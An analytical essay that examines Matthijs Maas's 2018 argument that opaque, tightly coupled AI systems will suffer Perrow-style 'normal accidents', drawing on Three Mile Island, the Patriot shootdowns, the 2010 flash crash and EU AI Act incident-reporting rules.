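# Matthijs Maas's argument that AI accidents are normal accidents needing governance

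## Normal accident theory before Maas

Matthijs Maas is a legal scholar who studies AI governance and worked at Copenhagen University's law faculty in 2018. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), he argued that many deployed AI systems are opaque, fast and tightly coupled, that some serious failures are therefore inevitable, and that regulators should plan for them. The paper appears on pages 223 to 228 of the proceedings of AIES 2018, a conference on AI, ethics and society held in New Orleans that February.

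The theory behind the paper comes from Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist of organisations. Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, then an article, *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). A normal accident, which Perrow also calls a system accident, arises when several small failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw, in a system with too little slack to contain the result. Such accidents are "normal" in the sense that their possibility is inherent in the system, though they may be very rare.

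### Three Mile Island

The plant, in Pennsylvania, had two water circuits. One ran through the reactor core and picked up heat, and the other carried that heat away and made steam for the turbines. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, draws on Perrow's book to recount the accident.

In the early hours of 28 March 1979, a seal leaked at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that the reactor needed for cooling. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed on the emergency line, so no water came through. A repair tag on the control panel covered the light that would have shown the valve was closed. The reactor heated up and shut down automatically, which ended the chain reaction. But a core still produces heat after shutdown, and the pressure kept rising. Within 13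 seconds of the start, a relief valve had opened to let off steam and then stuck open when it should have closed as the pressure fell.

The operators had about 2,000 alarms in the control room and no direct view of either valve. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, their instruments indicated that the relief valve was closed. The valve's indicator light showed only that the power to open it had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Scharre counts the light as another malfunction. Perrow, in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, calls the indications "correct, but misleading", which seems more accurate.

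The core also had no water-level gauge. The regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the operators inferred the water level from that in the pressurizer, a vessel connected to the reactor's own circuit. The pressurizer level was high, so they assumed that water covered the core and cut back the emergency supply, as they had been trained to do. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, more than 800 gallons a minute were then leaving the circuit and 50 were going in.

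The operators took eight minutes to find the closed emergency valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open relief valve. More than half the core melted. Perrow credits the insight that saved the rest to someone who had just arrived. Nobody died, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

Perrow counts four failures in this accident. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four on its own. Each explanation of the melted core is partly true, but none is enough without the others. Blaming the stuck valve doesn't explain why nobody closed the backup valve behind it, and blaming the operators, as the first investigations did, leaves out the light and the missing gauge.

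### Complexity, coupling and the grid

Perrow explains the accident by two properties of the plant. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that operators did not plan and cannot readily see. Feedback loops, interacting controls and instruments that measure things only indirectly all add to it. So do common-mode connections, where one component serves several functions. If that component fails, it causes trouble in several places at once, which Perrow calls a common-mode failure. A chemical plant that heats one stage of a process with waste heat from another has this sort of complexity. Perrow calls an assembly line linear, by contrast, because a breakdown in the middle has no surprising effect at the far end.

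Tight coupling means there is no slack between parts, so what happens in one immediately affects the next. The process cannot be delayed, its steps come in a fixed order, and the only buffers are those the designers planned in advance. People can improvise in a loosely coupled system.

A system can have either property without the other, so Perrow crossed them in a grid.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
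|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport, dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

When part of a dam gives way, the engineers understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or retract a bad decision. A factory can usually halt the line and fix the machine. The top right-hand cell is the only one where people face events that they neither understand nor have time to study.

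That cell is hard to manage, largely regardless of anyone's competence, because complexity and tight coupling require conflicting kinds of control. Decisions about a complex system should be decentralised, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of a small, odd interaction. But if the system is also tightly coupled, decisions need to be central, because the response has to be immediate and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both at once and saw no clear solution except massive redesign. On this view, society should redesign, shrink or abandon some systems.

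Systems can be redesigned to be less complex or less tightly coupled. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine, and air traffic controllers loosened their system when they could assign aircraft to separate narrow lanes. Perrow thought that almost all systems that began in the dangerous cell had moved away from it in some way. Such changes usually reduce efficiency. Canadian reactors, for example, were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less economical. Perrow placed systems on the grid largely by judgement. The encyclopedia entry praises a 1999 study of petrochemical plants, by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, for making complexity and coupling measurable.

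Any failure with a non-zero chance is "inevitable" in the sense that it will probably occur given enough exposure. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million independent uses, whether the technology is a light bulb or a reactor. Perrow adds that if nobody can list the possible interactions beforehand, nobody can estimate the probability of failure either, and that a safeguard against a known failure may itself create interactions its designers have not imagined.

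### Which accidents count

Perrow reserved the term for a minority of accidents. Component failure accidents are far more common. They follow from the failure of one part, or of parts linked in an expected sequence, and somebody could have prevented them. Other disasters result from bad management. The afterword to the 1999 edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* covers the best-known disasters since 1984, including the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. According to the encyclopedia entry, none of them were "truly system accidents"; designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes, and all the disasters were clearly avoidable. Perrow blamed the persistence of avoidable accidents on pressure to produce, on investigators with an interest in faulting operators, and on firms' ability to pass the costs to the public.

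Many readers have taken these same disasters to confirm the theory. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) said they bore out Perrow's warnings "perfectly".

The dividing line is not so easy to apply, though. Perrow writes that in the pure case no one did anything seriously wrong. Yet he also thought that people at every level of the company behind Three Mile Island had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. The plant counts as the model case because, on Perrow's analysis, an accident would have happened eventually even if they had tried hard. No accident report can settle that claim, because it concerns what would have happened under different conditions.

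Maas misclassifies the two shuttle accidents. The 2018 paper lists "Apollo 13, Challenger and Columbia" among the accidents that scholars have used the theory to understand, but Perrow expressly excluded Challenger, and the board that investigated Columbia found strong organisational parallels between the two losses. The paper's citation is also wrong. It cites page 23 of Perrow's 1984 book, which was published before Challenger broke up in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and which discusses Apollo 13 some 250 pages later. The error probably comes from Scharre's report, where a heading naming the same three spacecraft is on the same page as a footnote citing Perrow's page 23 for a quotation about Three Mile Island. Maas's case about AI does not depend on either shuttle, but the distinction between normal accidents and management failures matters in a paper about regulation, because a regulator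 can reasonably require better management but can't require people to foresee the unforeseeable.

### The rival theory, and Sagan's test

Other scholars, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, asked why so little goes wrong in similar systems. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. The standard examples are aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These scholars attributed the safety record to constant training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level, and they thought other organisations could copy these practices.

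The political scientist Scott Sagan compared normal accident theory with high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The theories disagree most sharply about redundancy. High-reliability theorists think backups make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts, while Perrow's side thinks they add complexity, hide faults and tempt people to take greater risks. High-reliability theorists also expect organisations to improve by trial and error, whereas normal accident theorists expect denial and faulty reporting to hinder learning.

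Sagan then tested both theories on the accidents and near misses of US nuclear forces in the Cold War. This choice favoured the optimists, because no weapon had ever gone off by accident and the military had every reason to be careful. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) summarises his finding that the American control system had all the characteristics that Perrow's theory associates with accident-prone organisations. Borrie's own examples include a false alarm on 3 June 1980, when a chip failed at the US air defence headquarters and computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Sagan also found drug abuse, alcoholism and indiscipline among people who worked with the weapons.

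Perrow welcomed the book and thought it improved the theory by showing how group interests and the limits of human reasoning make accidents more likely. But I think this addition also makes the theory less distinct. Good organisation is supposed to cure poor discipline and rivalry between departments, so the more the theory uses them to explain accidents, the less it relies on complexity and coupling.

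The nuclear record also leaves room to disagree with Sagan. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who specialises in the safety of complex systems, argues in the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that fifty years of false alarms led to no loss mostly because the designers were very conservative. In 1961, a bomber dropped two hydrogen bombs over North Carolina. One began its detonation sequence, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safety device had failed. Pessimists can cite the number of safeguards that failed together, and optimists the fact that the last one held. Both theories allow for a long run without a catastrophe, so Sagan closed by placing the burden of proof on those who expect safe management to last, and said they should not rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

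Perrow's camp has had a clear disappointment too, over the Y2K problem, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. The postscript to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* treats Y2K as the quintessential normal accident of the time. Many systems did fail, but separately. Programmers had repaired a great deal beforehand, so Y2K was not a clean test of the theory, but Perrow drew the broader lesson in *Accidents, Normal* that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". Perrow now suggested that the theory suits a single hard-wired system better than a loose web of systems.

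### Autonomous weapons

The first people to extend the theory towards AI worked on weapons. Borrie was a researcher at UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research. *A Limit to Safety* is about nuclear arms, but Borrie also gave a talk in New York in October 2014 on catastrophic accidents in complex systems and what they imply for "meaningful human control". This standard, proposed in debates on autonomous weapons, is that people should keep real control over the use of force. The talk is listed in the programme of UNIDIR's *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014).

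Maas's citation "Borrie 2014" refers to a third source, UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, which names no author and thanks Borrie as one of fourteen participants in an expert meeting. UNIDIR dates it to December 2016, ten months after Scharre's report. Borrie's talk therefore came first, followed by Scharre's report, which cites the talk, and then the paper that Maas relied on.

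Scharre asks how much damage a weapon could do between starting to misbehave and being corrected by a person. With a human in the loop, who must approve each attack, that interval is short. A human on the loop, who only supervises, may need time to notice and understand the fault. A fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and every weapon of the same type might share the flaw. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. In war, an enemy is also looking for the flaw, a problem that nuclear plants don't normally have.

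Scharre's main military case is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot mistook a British Tornado for a missile, and the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft failed. The operator accepted the machine's identification and authorised the shot. On 2 April, probably because of electromagnetic interference, another battery reported a missile that did not exist. Its crew brought the launcher to "ready" without realising that in its current mode this would make it fire, and the interceptor hit an American F-18. These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, although coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of 60 batteries.

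Scharre calls both shootdowns normal accidents, but the Tornado is a doubtful case by Perrow's standard because the failure sounds avoidable. The recognition system had performed badly in many exercises, the Defense Science Board could not understand why nobody had fixed it, and Scharre faults the design and the operators' training. The F-18 fits better, since investigators never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

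Scharre and UNIDIR disagree about the remedy. Scharre concludes that militaries should combine people and machines whenever possible and keep a person as the fail-safe, noting that the Patriot crews, despite their errors, stopped the firing after each incident. UNIDIR doubts that such teams are enough on their own. Automation changes the operator's job and often makes it harder, and a person who only partly understands what the machine is doing may not diagnose the fault in time to act.

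## Why Maas thinks AI systems are prone to normal accidents

Maas divides the governance problems of AI into "(ab)use" and "accident". The (ab)use problems arise when many people, firms and states use AI for their own ends, and they include unemployment, lost privacy, customised propaganda, automated hacking and autonomous weapons. AI might also help to find nuclear-armed submarines, which would weaken deterrence even if nothing malfunctioned. The accident problems arise when AI fails, and the rest of the paper is about these failures.

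Maas thinks regulators are likely to picture the wrong accidents. The familiar examples are factory robots, self-driving cars and malfunctioning chatbots. A factory robot can injure only the people near it, and anyone can see that a chatbot has produced nonsense. An error in an opaque, networked system may spread before anybody notices, so a regulator who reasons from robots and chatbots may underestimate how often AI fails and how far the damage reaches. (The contrast isn't perfect, since a whole fleet of self-driving cars can share one software fault.)

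The argument then rests on four claims about AI systems:

1. Many are complex and opaque.
2. Many are tightly coupled and fast.
3. The people who build and run them have aims besides safety.
4. Competition makes all of this worse.

According to Perrow's theory, systems that are both complex and tightly coupled have normal accidents sooner or later. If most complex AI systems are also tightly coupled, it follows that many AI systems will have normal accidents. Maas's claims about aims and competition give reason to expect more accidents, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. Maas adds that many AI applications "may be even more susceptible" than nuclear power or aviation, but gives no data for the comparison.

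### Complexity and opacity

Maas first points out that all software contains bugs, and cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Scharre's report gives the same figure but adds that rigorous testing has cut the rate to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases, which Maas leaves out. The F-35 fighter, with over 20 million lines of code, would have 300,000 to a million errors at the average rate and 2,000 to 10,000 at the tested rate. Maas's point holds because some errors remain either way, but the average is a poor estimate for systems on which lives depend.

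Bug counts are also the wrong measure for machine learning. A line of code can be wrong because a programmer wrote it to do something in particular. Training sets a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody specifies what any single weight should be. The code that trains the network or acts on its output can have bugs, but the network can fail without any. Scharre describes such a failure in a 2015 experiment on networks that generally identified objects as well as people do. The networks also classified images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence.

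The better evidence for opacity is that even a network's designers cannot fully explain its outputs. Maas writes that such networks are "intrinsically opaque" and that a formal proof of their behaviour is impossible. He cites UNIDIR's paper for this, but UNIDIR makes the weaker claim that such proofs are "currently" not possible. Maas acknowledges research on making models interpretable but describes the field as in its infancy.

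Opacity of this kind may not be complexity in Perrow's sense, which concerns how parts affect one another. Engineers at Three Mile Island understood every pump and valve, but the operators could not cope with how the parts interacted. By contrast, a network that labels photographs for a person to check is opaque but interacts with almost nothing. If it mistakes a dog for a cat, one part has failed, and any accident that follows is a component failure accident.

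No single weight fails when a network makes a mistake, so counting its millions of weights as interacting parts does not supply small failures that could combine. A better defence is that an opaque model makes the system around it harder to understand. Operators have to infer what is going on from the model's outputs, much as the operators at Three Mile Island inferred the water level in the core from a gauge elsewhere. Maas seems to mean this, since the paper describes the accident-prone unit as an assemblage of "sensors, algorithms, human operators". On this reading, an opaque model adds to interactive complexity only when people connect it to other things, and Maas has to show that they have done so in each application.

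Maas uses "common-mode failure" for failures whose source is unclear, because the cause might be a sensor, biased training data, a virus or an input that someone designed to fool the model. Perrow used it to mean the failure of one part that serves several functions. Perrow's meaning would have suited Maas's argument better, because a model that many products rely on is such a part, and its flaws appear in all of them at once.

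Maas also argues that opacity makes it harder to learn from near-accidents. After false alarms of a Soviet attack, American officers knew that something had nearly gone wrong. With some AI systems, it may be unclear what a near-accident would look like. In a possibly apocryphal story retold by UNIDIR, a network trained to recognise tanks had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Such a network gets the right answers for the wrong reason, so nobody would notice a near-accident until the weather changed. Maas infers that "we may not get many warning shots", and that a good record may be a poor guide to the scale of the eventual failure. This is a conjecture, since the paper gives no example, and Maas limits it to "certain AI applications".

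### Speed and added safeguards

Maas thinks many AI systems are more tightly coupled than reactors because they act so fast, especially in financial markets, in cyberspace and on the battlefield. But a fast system can still be loosely coupled, like a program that drafts a thousand decisions a second and then waits for a person to sign them. Speed becomes dangerous when outputs take effect without a check, because a human supervisor may then be too slow to stop the damage. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed, where a steering wheel gives an inattentive driver only "the illusion of control".

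Maas argues that automatic safeguards, such as software that monitors the system or shuts it down, can themselves cause accidents, because they are extra parts that can fail unnoticed or react in ways nobody planned. A simple calculation, which is not Maas's, shows why this is plausible. A system of *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between pairs of parts, so 10 parts have 45. Adding a monitor and an automatic shut-off raises the number of parts by a fifth, to 12, but raises the number of possible links by almost half, to 66.

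That is a worst case, however. If the designers connect each new device to a single part, the two devices add two links instead of 21. The calculation also leaves out the accidents that the safeguards prevent, so it supports the claim that a safeguard can cause an accident, but it can't show that adding the safeguard makes a system less safe.

### The Patriot and automation bias

Safeguards can also fail because people trust them too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's reports without checking them. In the paper's example, the Patriot's operators accepted its mistaken identification of the British Tornado. Maas adds that people who feel protected may take greater risks.

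Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how the crews came to trust the machine. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system meant to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot worked lower down, in cluttered airspace where it was much more likely to misidentify a target. The Army nevertheless used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, was delighted with the results, and then reduced its crews' training and experience. The crews' job was now mostly to watch. An American general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

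Maas uses the Patriot missile system to show that even a human in the loop may approve a wrong request out of habit. Scharre says the crew that shot down the Tornado was in the loop, with a person authorising each shot. But according to Hawley, commanders made arrangements after the shootdown so that the system could "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that at least some crews had been on the loop all along, supervising a system that fired automatically. If the crew that shot down the Tornado was among them, the case is evidence against human supervision more than against human approval.

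The arrangement Hawley describes was a safeguard, and it failed nine days later. Commanders had put the launchers on standby because they wanted a second look before anything fired. An officer who wanted only to prepare for the non-existent missile took the launchers off standby, and the Patriot shot down the F-18. The precaution had created a new way to misunderstand the system, but it probably didn't cause the accident, since a launcher left in automatic mode would presumably have fired at the false target anyway.

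Hawley calls such incidents normal accidents in Perrow's sense. Yet he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, in a paper that one of the Army's investigators later said had "predicted everything that happened". There were also warnings from training and combat. According to Scharre, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and the day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. Many people could have foreseen an accident like the loss of the F-18, though nobody foresaw the exact sequence of events.

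The case therefore partly supports people who blame organisations. Hawley recommends better training and constant wariness of the machine, the remedies of the high-reliability school. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the causes much further back, to a procurement system that often leaves software to contractors and limits what military users can contribute. But Hawley also thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The Army changed its training and procedures after 2003, but similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when crews faced situations they had not practised. The Patriot case is good evidence for automation bias but much weaker evidence that the accidents were inevitable.

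### Aims besides safety

Developers may have reasons to keep quiet about small failures. Maas gives the example of a team close to a deadline that would find it inconvenient to report a seemingly insignificant anomaly. Companies may also fear that sharing the details of an incident would reveal how their system works. Operators have to trade safety for performance. For example, people who use AI to look for weaknesses in a computer network want it to find unintuitive attacks and try them quickly, which makes it hard to predict. UNIDIR describes a similar problem in the military, where a commander may prefer radio silence to monitoring an autonomous weapon, and may not want the weapon to be so predictable that the enemy can counter it.

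Maas's point about conflicting aims is plausible, but it applies to most industries and fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument. Perrow didn't count disasters caused by bad management or pressure to produce as normal accidents, because somebody could have prevented them. If a company hides a fault to meet a deadline and the fault later hurts people, a regulator can punish the company or require it to report faults. Conflicting aims are a reason to expect more accidents, but many of the extra ones will be avoidable. The exception is the conflict that Perrow thought no organisation could resolve, between central control for a fast response and local control for a flexible one. Maas also mentions this conflict, as a tension between automating functions and decentralising them.

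### Competition and the flash crash

Maas considers the danger greatest where systems compete. The systems' data are incomplete or unreliable, each side wants to act faster than the other, and opponents try to hack or deceive each other's systems. Developers in a race may also release barely tested systems. No one can test beforehand how rival systems will interact because, as Scharre points out, competitors don't show each other their algorithms.

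The model case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. Investors were already nervous that day about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

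The 9% rule created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next. If volume rose to 50,000, it would sell about 4,500, even if most of the increase came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Something like this happened when high-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began to sell them again. Volume rose, the program sold faster, and the price of the E-Mini fell by about 3% in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7%.

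At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover, although the program kept selling until about 2:51. Trading in individual shares was disrupted more, because many firms had safeguards that paused their own trading after a sharp fall, so many potential buyers left the market together. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Over 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

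This case fits Perrow's theory better than the Patriot does. Most of the programs apparently worked as designed, and the damage came from how they interacted. The safeguards illustrate both sides of the argument about added devices, since one pause stopped the fall in the futures market while the firms' separate pauses made things worse for individual shares. But the case doesn't support the claim about opacity. The selling program's rule was simple enough for anyone to understand, although nobody understood the market it was selling into.

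The cause is also in dispute. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a trader in London with market manipulation, and the CFTC's head of enforcement called the trader "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. Scharre concludes from later research that several factors probably combined. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, had likewise found "no one culprit" in the statement *Crash Cart*. If manipulation did play a part, the crash would still fit the argument of Maas, who counts deliberate deception among the dangers of competition.

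Maas takes the comparison with war from a talk Scharre gave in Geneva in 2016. In a "flash war", the autonomous systems of two countries would react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone could intervene. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no circuit breakers like the pauses regulators can impose on stock markets.

No flash war has happened, and the analogy holds only if governments let machines escalate without human approval. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide on a response, but that still left time for one person to doubt the computer. A flash war would require armed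 forces to give up even those minutes, which competition might push them to do.

### Two exceptions, and the meaning of "inevitable"

Maas allows for two exceptions. One is decisions that people carry out slowly, such as sentencing. Maas regards bias in sentencing software as a serious problem, but courts take time to act on the software's output, so people have a chance to spot errors or test the results for statistical bias. This exception follows from the theory, because such a system is loosely coupled. But it depends on judges checking the output, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that they will. Biased scores can also harm thousands of defendants, one at a time, without anything that looks like an accident.

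The other exception covers healthcare, transport and critical infrastructure, where everyone involved wants safety and may therefore share what they learn. This exception is harder to reconcile with Perrow's theory, because everyone at a nuclear plant also wants it to run safely, and nuclear plants are the standard example of systems that have normal accidents. A shared interest in safety removes the harm that competition does and some of the conflict between aims, but it doesn't reduce complexity or coupling, and power grids and transport networks can have plenty of both.

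With these exceptions in place, it is odd that Maas also tells regulators to treat normal accidents "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability". The wording varies a good deal within six pages. In the abstract, "large-scale, cascading errors" are inevitable. Later, many systems are "likely to demonstrate at least some propensity" towards normal accidents, and by the conclusion "perfect safety may not be attainable". These statements are compatible only if "inevitable" applies to AI as a whole and not to each system. Even then, it could mean at least three things:

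- **Some failure is certain.** Sooner or later, some AI system somewhere will fail through an interaction that nobody foresaw.
- **Large failure is certain.** At least one such failure will spread widely before anyone can stop it.
- **Catastrophe is certain.** At least one will cause a disaster on the scale of a war.

The argument supports the claim that some failure is certain, because small chances of failure add up over enough uses. The exceptions don't matter here because many other systems are complex and tightly coupled.

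Maas asserts in the abstract that large failure is certain, but his argument doesn't establish it. If each use carried a fixed chance of a large failure, that chance would add up over time. For example, if one use in a million led to a failure, and one failure in a thousand spread, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one large failure in a billion uses. But the chance that a failure spreads depends on how much slack people build into the system, and they can add more after each small failure. In June 2010, a month after the flash crash, American regulators tried to limit how far failures could spread by introducing a five-minute pause in trading for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Sudden price falls continued, and Scharre reports that such pauses occurred more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Maas estimates neither the chance of a failure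 nor the chance that it spreads, and a regulator would need some idea of both to know whether "inevitable" means next year or in several centuries.

Maas presents catastrophe as possible, not certain, and says that interactions between rival systems "could" cause the flash war. Maas also qualifies the whole argument by saying that nobody can design these risks out of AI "without giving up on many of their benefits". Perrow thought much the same about reactors, and concluded that society might have to give up some of their benefits.

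## What Maas proposes, in 2018 and in later work

Maas calls the proposals in the 2018 paper "largely speculative", because nobody has a clear answer to how to prevent normal accidents. But he thinks AI systems are much easier to rearrange than the nuclear power plants Perrow wrote about, so regulators may be able to ask for changes that would be far too expensive in a reactor. Maas doesn't match every proposal to a cause, but most of the matches are easy to infer.

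| Proposal | Cause it acts on |
|---|---|
| Don't rely on a human in the loop alone | Automation bias |
| Loosen the coupling between parts | Tight coupling |
| Make systems less opaque, and fund research on explainable AI | Opacity |
| Limit autonomy or speed outside the intended environment | Speed, and situations nobody tested |
| Align organisations' aims with safety, and share incident reports and good practice | Aims besides safety, and secrecy |
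| Vary the architectures in use | Flaws that many systems share |
| Fund AI safety research | No single cause |
| Appeal to the precautionary principle | None; it justifies the other measures |

None of the measures Maas proposed in 2018 acts directly on competition, although he expects the worst accidents where systems compete. If one trading firm slows its programs down, its rivals gain, and an army is even less likely to slow its weapons down alone. Only a rule that binds all the competitors would help, and Maas didn't write about such rules until 2019.

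### The moral crumple zone

Maas warns that a human in the loop may at best serve to take the blame, and may at worst introduce new errors. The point about blame comes from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who may have had little real control over what happened.

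A month after the conference in New Orleans, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors criminally charged only the safety driver, not the company. The driver, who had the dull job of catching the computer's mistakes, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone, so some of the blame was fair. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its weak oversight of its drivers, and the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving.

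Maas doesn't object to human supervision where, as in sentencing, there is time to check the output.

### Slack, variety and precaution

A normal accident requires both complexity and tight coupling, so reducing either should help. A company could loosen the coupling by holding an AI system's decisions for an hour before they take effect, or by capping how many it can make before someone reviews them. Either measure would slow the system down, and speed is often the reason for using it.

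A limit on autonomy outside the intended environment would have applied to the Patriot's automatic mode, which came from a system built for a different setting. But such a limit works only if someone notices that the environment has changed and is willing to say so.

A made-up example shows the case for variety. Suppose three banks each use an AI model that fails on 1% of days. If they share one model, and its failures hit all of them at once, all three fail together on 1% of days. If they use three models that fail independently, all three fail together on only one day in a million, but the share of days when at least one bank has a failure rises from 1% to about 3%. Variety therefore leads to more small failures but fewer large ones, which is a good trade if people mainly fear the large ones.

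Real models would gain less than this, because developers train them on similar data and they tend to share weaknesses. Variety can also make a system harder to understand. Maas recommends variety as protection against flash crashes, but in the 2010 crash different firms' programs triggered each other. However, many of those firms had similar safeguards, which took buyers out of the market at the same moment. The crash therefore supports varying the safeguards much more strongly than varying everything.

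Under the precautionary principle, roughly, governments may act against a serious threat before they have full scientific proof of it. Maas describes it as an emerging principle of international law and thinks it suits risks that are "uncertain-yet-likely". A government could cite it against a company that demanded proof of danger before accepting any limits. The principle is much less useful for choosing the limits, particularly if Maas is right that safeguards can cause accidents too. A regulator who orders an automatic shut-off as a precaution may add a new hazard, and the principle applies to that hazard as well.

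### What the list leaves out

A regulator would have to supply most of the detail. Maas doesn't say how fast or opaque a system must be before a limit applies, who should set the limit, or what it would cost. He leaves part of this to further research, which might identify the most exposed sectors and where people could add slack without reducing the system's performance.

Maas also notes that unforeseeable accidents raise problems for liability and disaster insurance, but doesn't try to solve them. Negligence usually depends on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, so the victim of a true normal accident might have no claim against anyone. Strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, would avoid this and also give companies a reason to add slack to their systems.

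Maas also leaves out Perrow's most drastic remedy, which is to abandon a technology that nobody can make safe enough. He writes that people "necessarily and understandably" accept some risk from many technologies, and all of his proposals assume that the AI system will be used in some form. The omission is easier to defend for AI as a whole, which has thousands of unrelated uses, than for a particular use such as launching weapons.

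One of Maas's research ideas is that new AI systems might "perhaps after all" serve as reliable monitors of other AI systems, by learning to recognise the signs of failure. This fits badly with the rest of the paper, because by his own argument such a monitor would be one more opaque part, and people might trust it too much. Maas seems to know this, since he warns in the paper's last sentence that "the error always gets through".

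### Incident reporting since 2018

Lawmakers have taken incident reporting further than the other proposals. It may help even against accidents that nobody can foresee, because parts of a combination of failures may recur even if the whole combination is unlikely to. This happened before Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. As at Three Mile Island later, the operators saw a high level in the pressurizer and cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and no serious damage followed, but an engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. According to the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, the manufacturer had not passed this warning on to the plants by the time of the accident in March 1979. A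 working system for sharing incident reports might have prevented that accident, on which Perrow built the theory.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some reporting compulsory. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
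- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, the provider of a "high-risk" system (one for certain listed uses, such as hiring or running a power grid) must report a serious incident to a national authority. The provider normally has 15 days after learning of the incident, but 10 if someone died and two if infrastructure was disrupted. Separately, companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

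Judged by Maas's argument, these rules have several gaps. The definition requires actual harm, so it leaves out near misses like the one at Davis-Besse. The duty in Article 73 depends on the provider finding a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. That may be hard when the system is opaque, and harder when the harm comes from several companies' systems reacting to each other, since each company can reasonably suspect the others. The Act also doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, where Maas expects some of the worst accidents.

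The reports also go to authorities, not to other developers. This should ease companies' fear of giving away secrets, but other developers learn from an incident only if the authority passes the lesson on.

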